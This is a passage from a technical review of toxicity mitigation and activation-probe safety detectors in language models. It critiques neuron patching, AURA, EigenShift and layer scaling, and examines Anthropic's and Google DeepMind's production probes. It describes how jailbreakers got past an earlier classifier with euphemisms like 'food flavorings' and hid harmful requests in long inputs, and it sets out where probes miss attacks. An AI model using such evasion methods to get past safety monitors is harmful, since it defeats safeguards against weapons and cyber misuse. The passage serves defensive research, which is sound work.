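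They trained each model on 24,576 pairs and had it continue the 1,199 challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The Detoxify classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1. They defined toxic neurons as the 256 whose output vectors were most similar to the weight vector of their toxicity probe. This method selects neurons by their output rather than by the inputs that activate them. They then set the activations of these neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO.

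| Change to the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching four groups of neurons | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Steering against the probe's direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Changing 55% of neurons by 1% each | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

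DPO lowers GPT-2's toxicity score by 0.335, while patching the 256 neurons lowers it by 0.080, or 24% as much. The share is 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The 256 neurons make up only about 0.06% of the total in Mistral, so some neurons affect toxicity far more than most. But they do not account for most of the change.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction changed:

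Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w/‖w‖

As before, mᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its output vector. The probe's weight vector is w, and dividing it by its length ‖w‖ leaves only its direction. If Δᵢ is positive, the neuron pushes less towards toxicity after DPO than before.

A neuron whose output vector points away from toxicity can still contribute to it, because these models allow small negative activations. If the output vector has a projection of −0.4 on the toxicity direction and the activation is −0.10, the contribution is +0.04. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the contribution falls to +0.02, so Δᵢ is 0.02.

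Yang and colleagues took all the neurons with a positive Δᵢ and sorted them into four groups by these two signs:

| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO on the activation | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lowers it further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it | 3.2% | 24.6% |
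| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raises it towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Patching all four groups produces 121% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 117% in Mistral, 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. The explanation based on a few toxic neurons involves only neurons in the first row. Patching every neuron in that row produces 41% of the reduction in GPT-2 and less than 8% in each of the other models.

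The four groups together contain 52–58% of the neurons in each model, and in Llama each group holds about a quarter of these, as one would expect if the two signs were unrelated. The groups are therefore not four kinds of specialised neuron. The researchers chose the neurons by looking at what DPO had done and left out those that had moved towards toxicity, which probably explains how patching could reduce toxicity more than DPO did in two models. However, patching the excluded neurons made the models more toxic, so the reduction was not just a side effect of changing half the network.

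The last row of the first table gives stronger evidence because that method uses no information from the fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe's direction or its opposite and changed their activations by 1%, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models. These tiny changes add up because they all push the same way. They also made the writing somewhat worse. In Llama, the measure of overlap with reference sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO.

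A simpler version replaced the probe with the difference between the average token vectors of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "peace". It was less effective than DPO at the same setting, but lowered Mistral's score from 0.507 to 0.239. Swearing therefore probably accounts for much of what the classifier scores as toxic in this test.

A whole layer's toxicity direction can change what the model writes as well as detect toxic text. Steering the model by subtracting the probe's weight vector from the final layer's residual stream produced 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, far more than patching the 256 neurons. But the final layer feeds straight into the vocabulary scores, and the tokens closest to the probe are mostly obscenities, so subtracting the probe almost automatically makes them less likely. The result does not show that the model normally uses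 this direction when generating text.

All of these calculations treat toxicity as a single direction, which may be too simple. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues also extracted three directions from the output vectors of 128 toxic neurons. Most neurons' output vectors pointed towards toxicity along some of these directions and away from it along others, so the researchers could no longer sort the neurons into clear groups. If insults and threats have different directions, separate probes for each should steer a model better than a single toxicity probe.

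### Damping neurons according to how well they detect

Suau and colleagues choose neurons by what they detect. Under AURA's damping rule, described earlier, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its value, and one with 0.55 keeps 90%. The rule doesn't depend on what the neuron writes, so if detection were unrelated to generation, we would not expect AURA to reduce toxic output in particular.

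The researchers tested it on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They compared it with zeroing the neurons that had the highest AUROC, choosing the best number to zero for each model.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity with AURA | Toxicity with zeroing | Perplexity before | Perplexity with AURA | Perplexity with zeroing |
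|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

On Mistral, AURA cut toxicity by 54% and raised perplexity by 12%. Human annotators rated continuations from models with AURA as about half as toxic on average. So a score that measures only detection can guide a useful intervention.

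A control experiment with random neurons makes this evidence much stronger. In MPT-7B, Suau and colleagues halved the activations of randomly chosen neurons in five separate runs. Perplexity got worse, but toxicity hardly changed, whereas halving the activations of the best detectors lowered it by a factor of up to 2.3. So the effect must depend on which neurons they damp, at least in this model.

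Suau and colleagues' comparison with random neurons does not fully support their conclusion that the neurons they selected generate toxicity. Neurons that respond to swear words might affect writing more than random neurons only because they have larger activations or respond to informal language in general. Damping neurons that are equally active and detect some other concept equally well would be a more demanding test.

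A detector could also affect writing indirectly. Models tend to continue toxic prompts in the same style, so damping a detector might work by making later layers less sensitive to toxicity in the prompt. But AURA also reduced Mistral's toxicity score on non-toxic prompts, from 0.283 to 0.088, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That was a larger relative reduction than on toxic prompts, where the score fell from 0.738 to 0.486. Even when the prompt is harmless, some of the damped neurons may detect toxic words that the model has just written and make it more likely to continue in the same way.

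AURA damps every neuron that scores above 0.5, most of them only slightly, so it also doesn't test single neurons. Zeroing a smaller number of the best detectors was much less effective in MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, which suggests that many weaker neurons contribute in those models. In Mistral and Llama 2, zeroing did better than AURA on both toxicity and perplexity. But in Llama 2 it lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests by about 4 percentage points, while AURA left it almost unchanged.

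### Why the same baseline can look harmless or disastrous

Shaik and colleagues repeated these experiments as baselines for their own method and got very different results. Suau and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.78 after zeroing expert neurons in Mistral-7B, while Shaik and colleagues measured 43,491. The unmodified model had almost the same perplexity in both papers (6.24 and 6.26), so a difference in test text is unlikely to explain the gap.

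The most likely reason is the number of neurons. Suau and colleagues tried several numbers and, among those that raised perplexity by less than 2, reported the one with the lowest toxicity. In MPT-7B, zeroing more than 2,000 neurons made both toxicity and perplexity worse, and zeroing every neuron above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000.

Shaik and colleagues do not state how many neurons they zeroed, but a perplexity of 43,491 would be expected if they zeroed every neuron above 0.5. In their detection experiments, 23% of Ministral's neurons passed that threshold. The same share of the roughly 1.05 million units that Suau and colleagues searched in Mistral-7B would be about 240,000. If Shaik and colleagues used that threshold here, their result shows that zeroing nearly a quarter of those units breaks the model, but it does not test the effect of zeroing a few well-chosen neurons.

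The results for AURA also differ, even though AURA has no settings to tune. On Mistral, Shaik and colleagues found that it cut toxicity by 32% and raised perplexity by 32%, compared with 54% and 12% in the original paper. On Llama 2, they report a perplexity of 19.3, compared with 7.96 in the original. They may have used different sentences to find the neurons or implemented the damping differently. They also measure toxicity on another scale, on which unmodified Mistral scores 9.89% instead of 0.380, so the relative reductions are only roughly comparable.

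These discrepancies affect how EigenShift compares with AURA. EigenShift cut toxicity in Mistral by 53% and raised perplexity by 58%. It does better than AURA according to the EigenShift paper's figures for AURA, but worse according to the original figures.

### EigenShift: damping directions in the output matrix

EigenShift leaves the neurons alone and changes the large matrix W that turns the final hidden state h into vocabulary scores. Shaik and colleagues first apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler parts:

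W = UΣVᵀ

The vocabulary scores are then a sum with one term per direction:

scores = σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · h)u₂ + … + σ_d(v_d · h)u_d

Each vᵢ is a direction in the hidden state, and vᵢ · h measures how far h points along it. Each uᵢ lists how much that direction raises or lowers the score of every vocabulary entry, and the singular value σᵢ sets the overall strength. In a Llama 2 model with 4,096 entries in its hidden state, the sum has 4,096 terms. The method has three further steps:

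1. Let the model write, and use a classifier to find the toxic tokens.
2. For each direction, take the average of vᵢ · h just before toxic tokens and subtract its average before non-toxic tokens.
3. Choose the k directions with the largest differences, and multiply their singular values by a factor α below 1.

Suppose v · h is 2 for some direction, σ is 3, and u has an entry of 0.5 for a swear word and −0.1 for a neutral word. The direction adds 3 to the swear word's score and subtracts 0.6 from the neutral word's, a gap of 3.6. Setting α to 0.5 halves the gap to 1.8. Because the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, this divides the ratio of the swear word's probability to the neutral word's by about six.

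To rank the methods, Shaik and colleagues combine the two outcomes into one score, called TPH. It is the harmonic mean of T, the relative reduction in toxicity, and 1/(1 + |P|), where P is the relative change in perplexity. By this measure, EigenShift beats the other methods on four of the five models in the main comparison, with AURA ahead only on MPT-7B. That exception comes from a calculation error. The printed reductions for MPT-7B do not match the toxicity rates in the same row, which started at 11.13%:

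| Method | Toxicity afterwards | Printed reduction | Recalculated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 1.76% | 99.84% | 84.2% |
| Uniform damping | 0.06% | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| AURA | 2.83% | 99.75% | 74.6% |
| EigenShift | 2.33% | 79.07% | 79.1% |

The three wrong figures appear to come from mixing fractions with percentages. For example, dividing 0.0283 by 11.13 gives a reduction of 99.75%, but the numerator should be 2.83. The error carries over into AURA's TPH score, which should be about 81 instead of the printed 93.94. EigenShift's score of 87.74 is correct, so on these data it outscores AURA on MPT-7B too.

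EigenShift cut toxicity by 79% in MPT-7B, with a perplexity increase of only 1.5%, and by 51% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with an increase of under 5%. In GPT2-XL, it cut toxicity by only 9%.

The results for different settings on Llama 2 raise doubts about whether the chosen directions are specific to toxicity. The main result comes from removing 1,024 of the 4,096 directions entirely (α = 0):

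| Directions removed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 9.42% | 6.24 |
| 41 | 9.37% | 6.26 |
| 410 | 9.21% | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 4.71% | 9.84 |

Going from 5 to 410 removed directions lowers toxicity by only 0.2 points, while removing the next 614 lowers it by 4.5 points. If the ranking identified the directions that produce toxicity, removing the top few hundred should have the largest effect. Removing the first five does seem to lower toxicity by 1.7 points, but damping them by just 10% gives a slightly lower rate (9.28%) than removing them. The unmodified model's score may therefore come from a run with different conditions. If its true rate were about 9.4%, the main reduction would be 50% instead of 58%.

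The ranking may be part of the problem. Reversing the signs of both vᵢ and uᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of each direction is arbitrary. But reversing it also reverses the sign of the difference used for ranking. A direction with a large negative difference is as strongly associated with toxicity as one with a large positive difference, yet it goes to the bottom of the list. Ranking by absolute value would avoid this. Removing 1,024 random directions as a control would show how much the ranking matters.

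### Do detection and generation use separate components?

Shaik and colleagues argue that neuron-based methods confuse the units that detect toxicity with the units that generate it. They conclude from EigenShift that the two kinds of unit occupy distinct subspaces in the output layer, and that developers can therefore suppress toxic writing without affecting detection.

The EigenShift experiment cannot show whether detection and generation use different neurons. The output matrix comes after all the layers, so changing it leaves every activation for a given text the same. A probe on any layer would give a comment the same score before and after the edit, even if the researchers had set the whole matrix to zero. Detection would therefore stay intact even if it used exactly the same neurons as generation. In models that also use this matrix to look up token vectors, including GPT-2, this holds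 only if the edit is applied to a separate copy.

EigenShift also uses a kind of detection to choose its directions, selecting those with higher readings just before a toxic token. Detecting that a toxic token is about to occur differs from detecting toxicity in a comment the model reads, but this difference does not show that separate components handle the two.

Shaik and colleagues checked for side effects using three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points. This suggests the models can still answer questions, but the test does not measure whether they can still recognise toxic text.

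They also claim that suppressing detectors damages a model's ability to recognise toxicity. This is less clear for damping, because halving all of a neuron's values keeps the texts in the same order and so leaves its AUROC unchanged. A retrained probe can also double the neuron's weight to compensate. Damping could still harm detection indirectly by changing the inputs to later layers. Zeroing a neuron destroys its signal, although other neurons may carry the same information.

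A direct test would change units inside the layers and, after each change, measure how well a retrained probe detects toxic text and how much toxic text the model writes. If the two abilities depended on separate units, damping one set should lower the probe's AUROC without affecting the model's writing, and damping another set should reduce toxic writing without affecting the probe. AURA's results suggest at least some overlap, because neurons chosen for detection affected toxic writing far more than random ones did.

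### Scaling whole layers

Beniwal and Singh rank whole layers by the summed activation differences described earlier, then multiply the output of the highest-scoring attention or MLP blocks by a factor below 1. In one version, the factor depends on the share of a layer's total difference that comes from its top tenth of units, so layers with a more concentrated difference are scaled down more.

The method scales every unit in the layer equally, even though a small subset of neurons dominates Qwen-2.5's high-scoring MLP layers. The top tenth of units dominates to some extent by definition. If the differences followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the top tenth would account for about 26% of the total absolute difference, so only a much larger share would indicate that toxicity is concentrated in a few neurons.

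The harshest version of the method, which applies the full reduction to all selected layers, raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 13 to 135 in one test. Milder versions increased perplexity by less than 10 in every other configuration.

Beniwal and Singh also developed a method that permanently edits the matrix W at the output of a block:

new W = W − α · δμᵀ / (‖μ‖² + ε)

Here μ is the average activation on toxic prompts, δ is that average minus the average on neutral prompts, α sets the strength, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For an input h, the edit subtracts a multiple of δ that grows with μ · h. (As printed, δ has the wrong length for an MLP block's output matrix, so the researchers' code must differ slightly from the formula.)

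The edit is meant to leave neutral text unchanged, on the assumption that its activations are perpendicular to μ, the average activation for toxic text. That assumption is unlikely to hold, since toxic and neutral texts usually have much in common. If the average activations were (10, 1) for toxic text and (10, 0) for neutral text, the average correction to neutral text would be 99% as large as the one to toxic text. The edit would then work much like steering, which pushes all texts in the same direction.

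Editing MLP blocks gives the best results. In TinyLlama, it reduced the share of outputs that the guard model PolyGuard flagged as unsafe from 44.6% to 29.8%, while perplexity rose from 17.6 to 19.5. In Gemma, it reduced the share flagged by another guard model, Llama Guard, from 0.4% to zero, which Beniwal and Singh describe as complete elimination. All the published rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 outputs per test, so the reduction in Gemma is probably two fewer flagged texts.

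The two guard models often give conflicting results. In one test before any editing, PolyGuard flagged 37.8% of Llama-3.2-3B's outputs and Llama Guard flagged 2.2%. When Beniwal and Singh edited attention blocks instead of MLP blocks, PolyGuard's rate rose by 3.6 points for Llama and 4.6 for TinyLlama, while Llama Guard's results improved. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the edits made the models refuse more often and that PolyGuard counts refusals against a model.

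Very strong edits made the models' output incoherent. Llama's perplexity rose above 9,000, and both guard models flagged none of its outputs. Gemma's perplexity rose to about 1,700, but PolyGuard flagged 21 percentage points more of its outputs than before. The toxicity rate of incoherent text therefore does not show whether an edit worked, and this includes the 0% that Shaik and colleagues report for Mistral after zeroing its expert neurons.

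## Detectors built for use in live systems

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design for detectors that read the activations of their own commercial models. Both designs use whole activation vectors rather than single neurons. Anthropic's probe combines the vectors from every layer, while Google DeepMind's probes read the residual-stream vector at one layer halfway through the model. The designs reflect what the two developers thought worth building, but neither paper reports testing a single neuron, so they are not evidence that single neurons perform worse.

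Anthropic's probe is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's is meant to detect help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's should flag even a polite request for nerve-agent instructions, and neither probe should flag an insult. Their detection rates therefore don't measure how well they would detect toxic language, but a toxicity detector would face many of the same engineering problems.

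### From a thousand token scores to one

One of those problems is token pooling, which gets harder as texts get longer. Suppose a probe gives one toxic word a score of 10 and the other 999 tokens in the text a score of 0. The toxic word barely raises the mean, to 0.01, while the maximum is 10.

A moving average is a compromise. It can average the last 16 tokens, or it can be exponential, which means updating a running value e at each token from the new score s:

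new e = α · s + (1 − α) · old e

With α = 0.5, a spike of 10 raises e from 0 to 5, and e then falls to 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The detector takes the highest value that the average reaches. The table compares the single spike with a passage of 16 consecutive tokens that each score 3:

| Pooling method | One token at 10 | Sixteen tokens at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole text | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 10 | 3 |
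| Highest 16-token average | 0.63 | 3 |
| Highest exponential average, α = 0.5 | 5 | 3 |

If the spike is a mistake on a harmless word, the scores in its column stay the same. The maximum then gives the false spike more than three times the score of a consistently suspicious passage. The 16-token average scores the passage higher, but it also lowers the score of a real one-word slur to 0.63. An exponential average with α = 0.5 weights recent tokens so heavily that it behaves much like the maximum.

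The maximum also becomes less reliable as texts get longer. If one harmless token in 10,000 produces a false spike, and spikes are independent, at least one false spike appears in about 1% of 100-token texts, about 10% of 1,000-token texts, and nearly all 900,000-token texts.

### Anthropic's probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The previous system used two separate language models, one to check prompts and one to check responses. Attackers got past it by, for example, having Claude refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks harmless when the response is checked alone. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned Claude Haiku model that checks the response together with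 the prompt. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation, which the researchers used a probe to reduce.

At each token, the researchers join the activation vectors of all the layers into one long vector ψ and compute a linear score:

z = w · ψ + b

The model has already computed these activations to write its response, so the only extra work is multiplying them by w. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 entries each. The probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters.

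During training, the researchers average z over the last 16 tokens so that one stray high value cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In live use, they switch to an exponential moving average because it requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

The labels create another difficulty, because each covers a whole exchange while the probe has to judge every token as it arrives. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which only one turns to making a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token t by the smoothed score z̄:

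weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all tokens

The constant τ sets how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the researchers use τ = 1. Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −3, −2 and 3. The last point gets 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.07, because the probe gave a high score when the harm appeared and its low scores for the opening carry little weight. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.74. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.02, compared with 1.07 under equal weights. Training therefore penalises a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system where a single flag can cut off a response.

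The researchers trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, all from people whose attempts were not in the training data. They set every detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It beat the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost matched the larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

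Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. This is better evidence for combining layers than SIREN's results, because the classifier here was always linear.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with Haiku's than the two language models' scores did with each other, so averaging helped for the same reason that adding up units with weakly related errors does. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.

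### What the cheap first stage saves

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

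The table compares this system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Computation, relative to the oldest | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
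| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the system, puts the added computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first published version to 0.05%. Compared with the researchers' own reimplementation of that version, which refused 0.073%, the drop is 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

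The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is weak, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If attempts succeed independently, a system as vulnerable as the one with two classifiers in sequence would have about a 48% chance of showing one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts, and even a system as vulnerable as the oldest would have about a 12% chance. The researchers also changed half of the target questions and the rewards between campaigns. The results do support the claim that replacing the first classifier with a probe greatly reduced the system's computation without making it obviously easier to break.

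### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) were mainly concerned with long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, and an attacker can hide a request for help with a cyberattack among several repositories of ordinary code. Training probes on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations do not fit into the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for probes they could train on short prompts and still use on very long ones.

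They trained on 3,175 examples with activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from the linear probes, most of the designs first pass each token's vector through a small neural network. The main difference between them is how they pool the tokens:

- **Mean:** a linear score for each token, averaged over the whole input.
- **Exponential average:** the same linear scores, pooled by taking the highest value of a moving average with α = 0.5.
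- **Attention:** a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- **MultiMax:** several learned scores per token. The probe takes the maximum of each over the input and adds up the maxima.
- **Rolling means:** an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens, followed by the maximum over all the runs.

The table gives error rates in percent. "Long" inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. The rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story. The last row gives the error rates of a language model that the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs.

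| Detector | False alarms on long inputs | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Exponential average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
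| Rolling means | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The mean fails on long attacks for the same reason as in the worked example. The exponential average catches nearly all of them but raises false alarms on one in seven long inputs. It also flags 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which makes its low miss rates elsewhere in the table less impressive.

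Attention probes miss harmful content in long inputs because their weights have to add up to 1. If a probe gives one harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, that token receives 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token input but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token input. Kramár and colleagues write that attention causes false alarms on long inputs, but their table shows no false alarms and many misses. When they trained a probe with attention and then changed only the pooling, to MultiMax, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

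Rolling means avoid both problems fairly well, and Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further experiments. It still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of rewritten ones. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

Poor training may also have hurt the mean's results. On 12 public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same software reached a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. The researchers suspect that they had tuned their settings for larger probes. Better training would probably not have fixed the mean's results on long inputs, but it might have narrowed the gap elsewhere.

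### How firm the ranking is

Kramár and colleagues rank the detectors by a weighted average of their error rates, with stated weights of 5 for misses, 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The rolling means probe scores 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%, where lower is better. However, these scores follow from the individual error rates only if misses have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the probe would score about 4.2% and Flash about 3.1%, putting the probe somewhat further behind.

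Kramár and colleagues repeatedly warn that their error bars are wide. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Another 100 runs could have produced a noticeably different best version. When they simulated repeating this process, rolling means beat the mean every time, but beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to improve programs, only 51% of the time. They therefore decline to recommend a single best design. The results support pooling over short spans of tokens rather than the whole input, but not a ranking of the leading designs.

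Pairing a probe with a language model worked better than either alone. In Google DeepMind's version, the probe decides by itself when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, the pair had a lower error than Flash alone. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash, at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars for most of these settings overlap. In this design, as in Anthropic's, an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless is not checked again.

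### What the companies say they have deployed

Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic uses their system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their traffic figures come from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes the same month simply as "deployment" in its announcement. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was also deploying probes to flag potential misuse as Claude writes. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic introduced the six probes, all for cybersecurity, with Claude Opus 4.6.

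Google DeepMind says its findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not say which design these versions use, and they report no refusal or error rates from live traffic.

None of these systems is a toxicity detector, but some of what their developers learned should apply to one. If the operator is already running the model and can read its activations, a probe adds very little compute, whatever labels it was trained on. The arithmetic of pooling doesn't depend on the labels either.

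Cunningham and colleagues smooth over 16 tokens because they expect genuine harm to show up consistently, which is reasonable for weapon instructions that run for paragraphs. A toxicity detector probably needs a shorter window because a slur can be a single token, but a shorter window will also make it react more strongly to one swear word in a friendly message or a quotation.

### One direction at one layer, or many layers

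In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, presented at EACL, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) argue that one direction at one layer is enough to separate safe from unsafe text. This appears to contradict Anthropic's choice of layers. They tested academic models, four encoders and four decoders, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The tests covered eight subject areas and 16 languages other than English, and included some actual toxicity data.

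For each layer, they use the earlier formula w = Σ⁻¹Δμ to calculate the direction that best separates the two classes relative to the variation within them. They then train a linear probe on the layer whose direction has the highest AUROC on 100 validation texts. A probe needs only 500 labelled examples, or 200 for each of the 16 languages.

The F1 scores for Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest model overall, vary widely by task:

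| Test data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.98 |
| Social media, three types of platform | 0.80–0.83 |
| Sixteen languages | 0.75 (Arabic) to 0.84 (German) |
| ToxiGen, machine-generated implicit hate speech | 0.75 |

The researchers fitted a separate direction for each subject area, language and model, although the title suggests one direction for everything. Their results show that each kind of unsafe text has some direction that works reasonably well. To show that the kinds share a single direction, they would have to train a probe on one subject area, such as finance, and test it on another, such as social media.

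Toxicity gave the weakest result of the English tests. If half the ToxiGen texts are toxic, a detector that flags every text has an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest improvement. For Llama, 20 times as many training examples raised F1 by only about 0.01, so the amount of training data was not the main limit. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction does not fully capture subtle toxicity.

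They also claim to show that the direction has a causal role in the model, but their test cannot show this. They subtract α times the direction from a text's activations and then classify the result with the same probe. For a probe with weights w, this lowers the score by exactly α‖w‖, so a large enough α always turns "unsafe" into "safe". The same would happen with a probe trained on random labels. A random direction, which they use for comparison, has little effect because it is nearly perpendicular to w. They do not examine what the model writes after the subtraction.

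Choosing a layer, training the probe and classifying roughly 250,000 ToxiGen texts took 974 seconds with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 13,383 seconds for the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. Nearly all of the probe's time was spent running Llama-3.2-3B, a step that an operator already using that model would not need to repeat.

The layer-by-layer results show why one layer can look sufficient. On ToxiGen, the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B climbs from 0.55 at the input to 0.83 at layer 13 of 28, then stays between 0.80 and 0.82, so almost any layer in the second half would do about as well as any other. But layers with equal scores can make different mistakes, in which case combining them would still help. Ermellino and colleagues did not try combining layers.

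The two studies also measure success at very different thresholds. Ermellino and colleagues report F1, which a moderate number of false alarms lowers only slightly, while Cunningham and colleagues allow their probe to flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If two detectors have normally distributed scores and d′ values of 3 and 4, their AUROCs are 0.98 and nearly 1.00. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, the weaker detector catches 46% of harmful texts and the stronger one 82%. Extra layers could therefore matter a great deal to a company that screens millions of conversations, even if they barely change the scores in an academic benchmark.

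An all-layer linear probe is also a single direction, but in a much larger space, so the two papers differ less on geometry than their descriptions suggest. Whether the larger space helps detect toxicity is still an open question. Researchers could test this by training a one-layer probe and an all-layer probe on the same toxicity labels, with the same pooling, and comparing how much toxic content each catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

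## How detectors fare when data, wording or the model changes

Researchers usually test a detector on texts from the same dataset they trained it on. In use, it will encounter new topics and phrasings, people trying to evade it and, eventually, a new version of the model. Papers call a detector "robust" when it still works after any one of these changes, but it can fail badly after another. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from detectors for harmful requests rather than for toxicity.

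### How a probe learns the wrong thing

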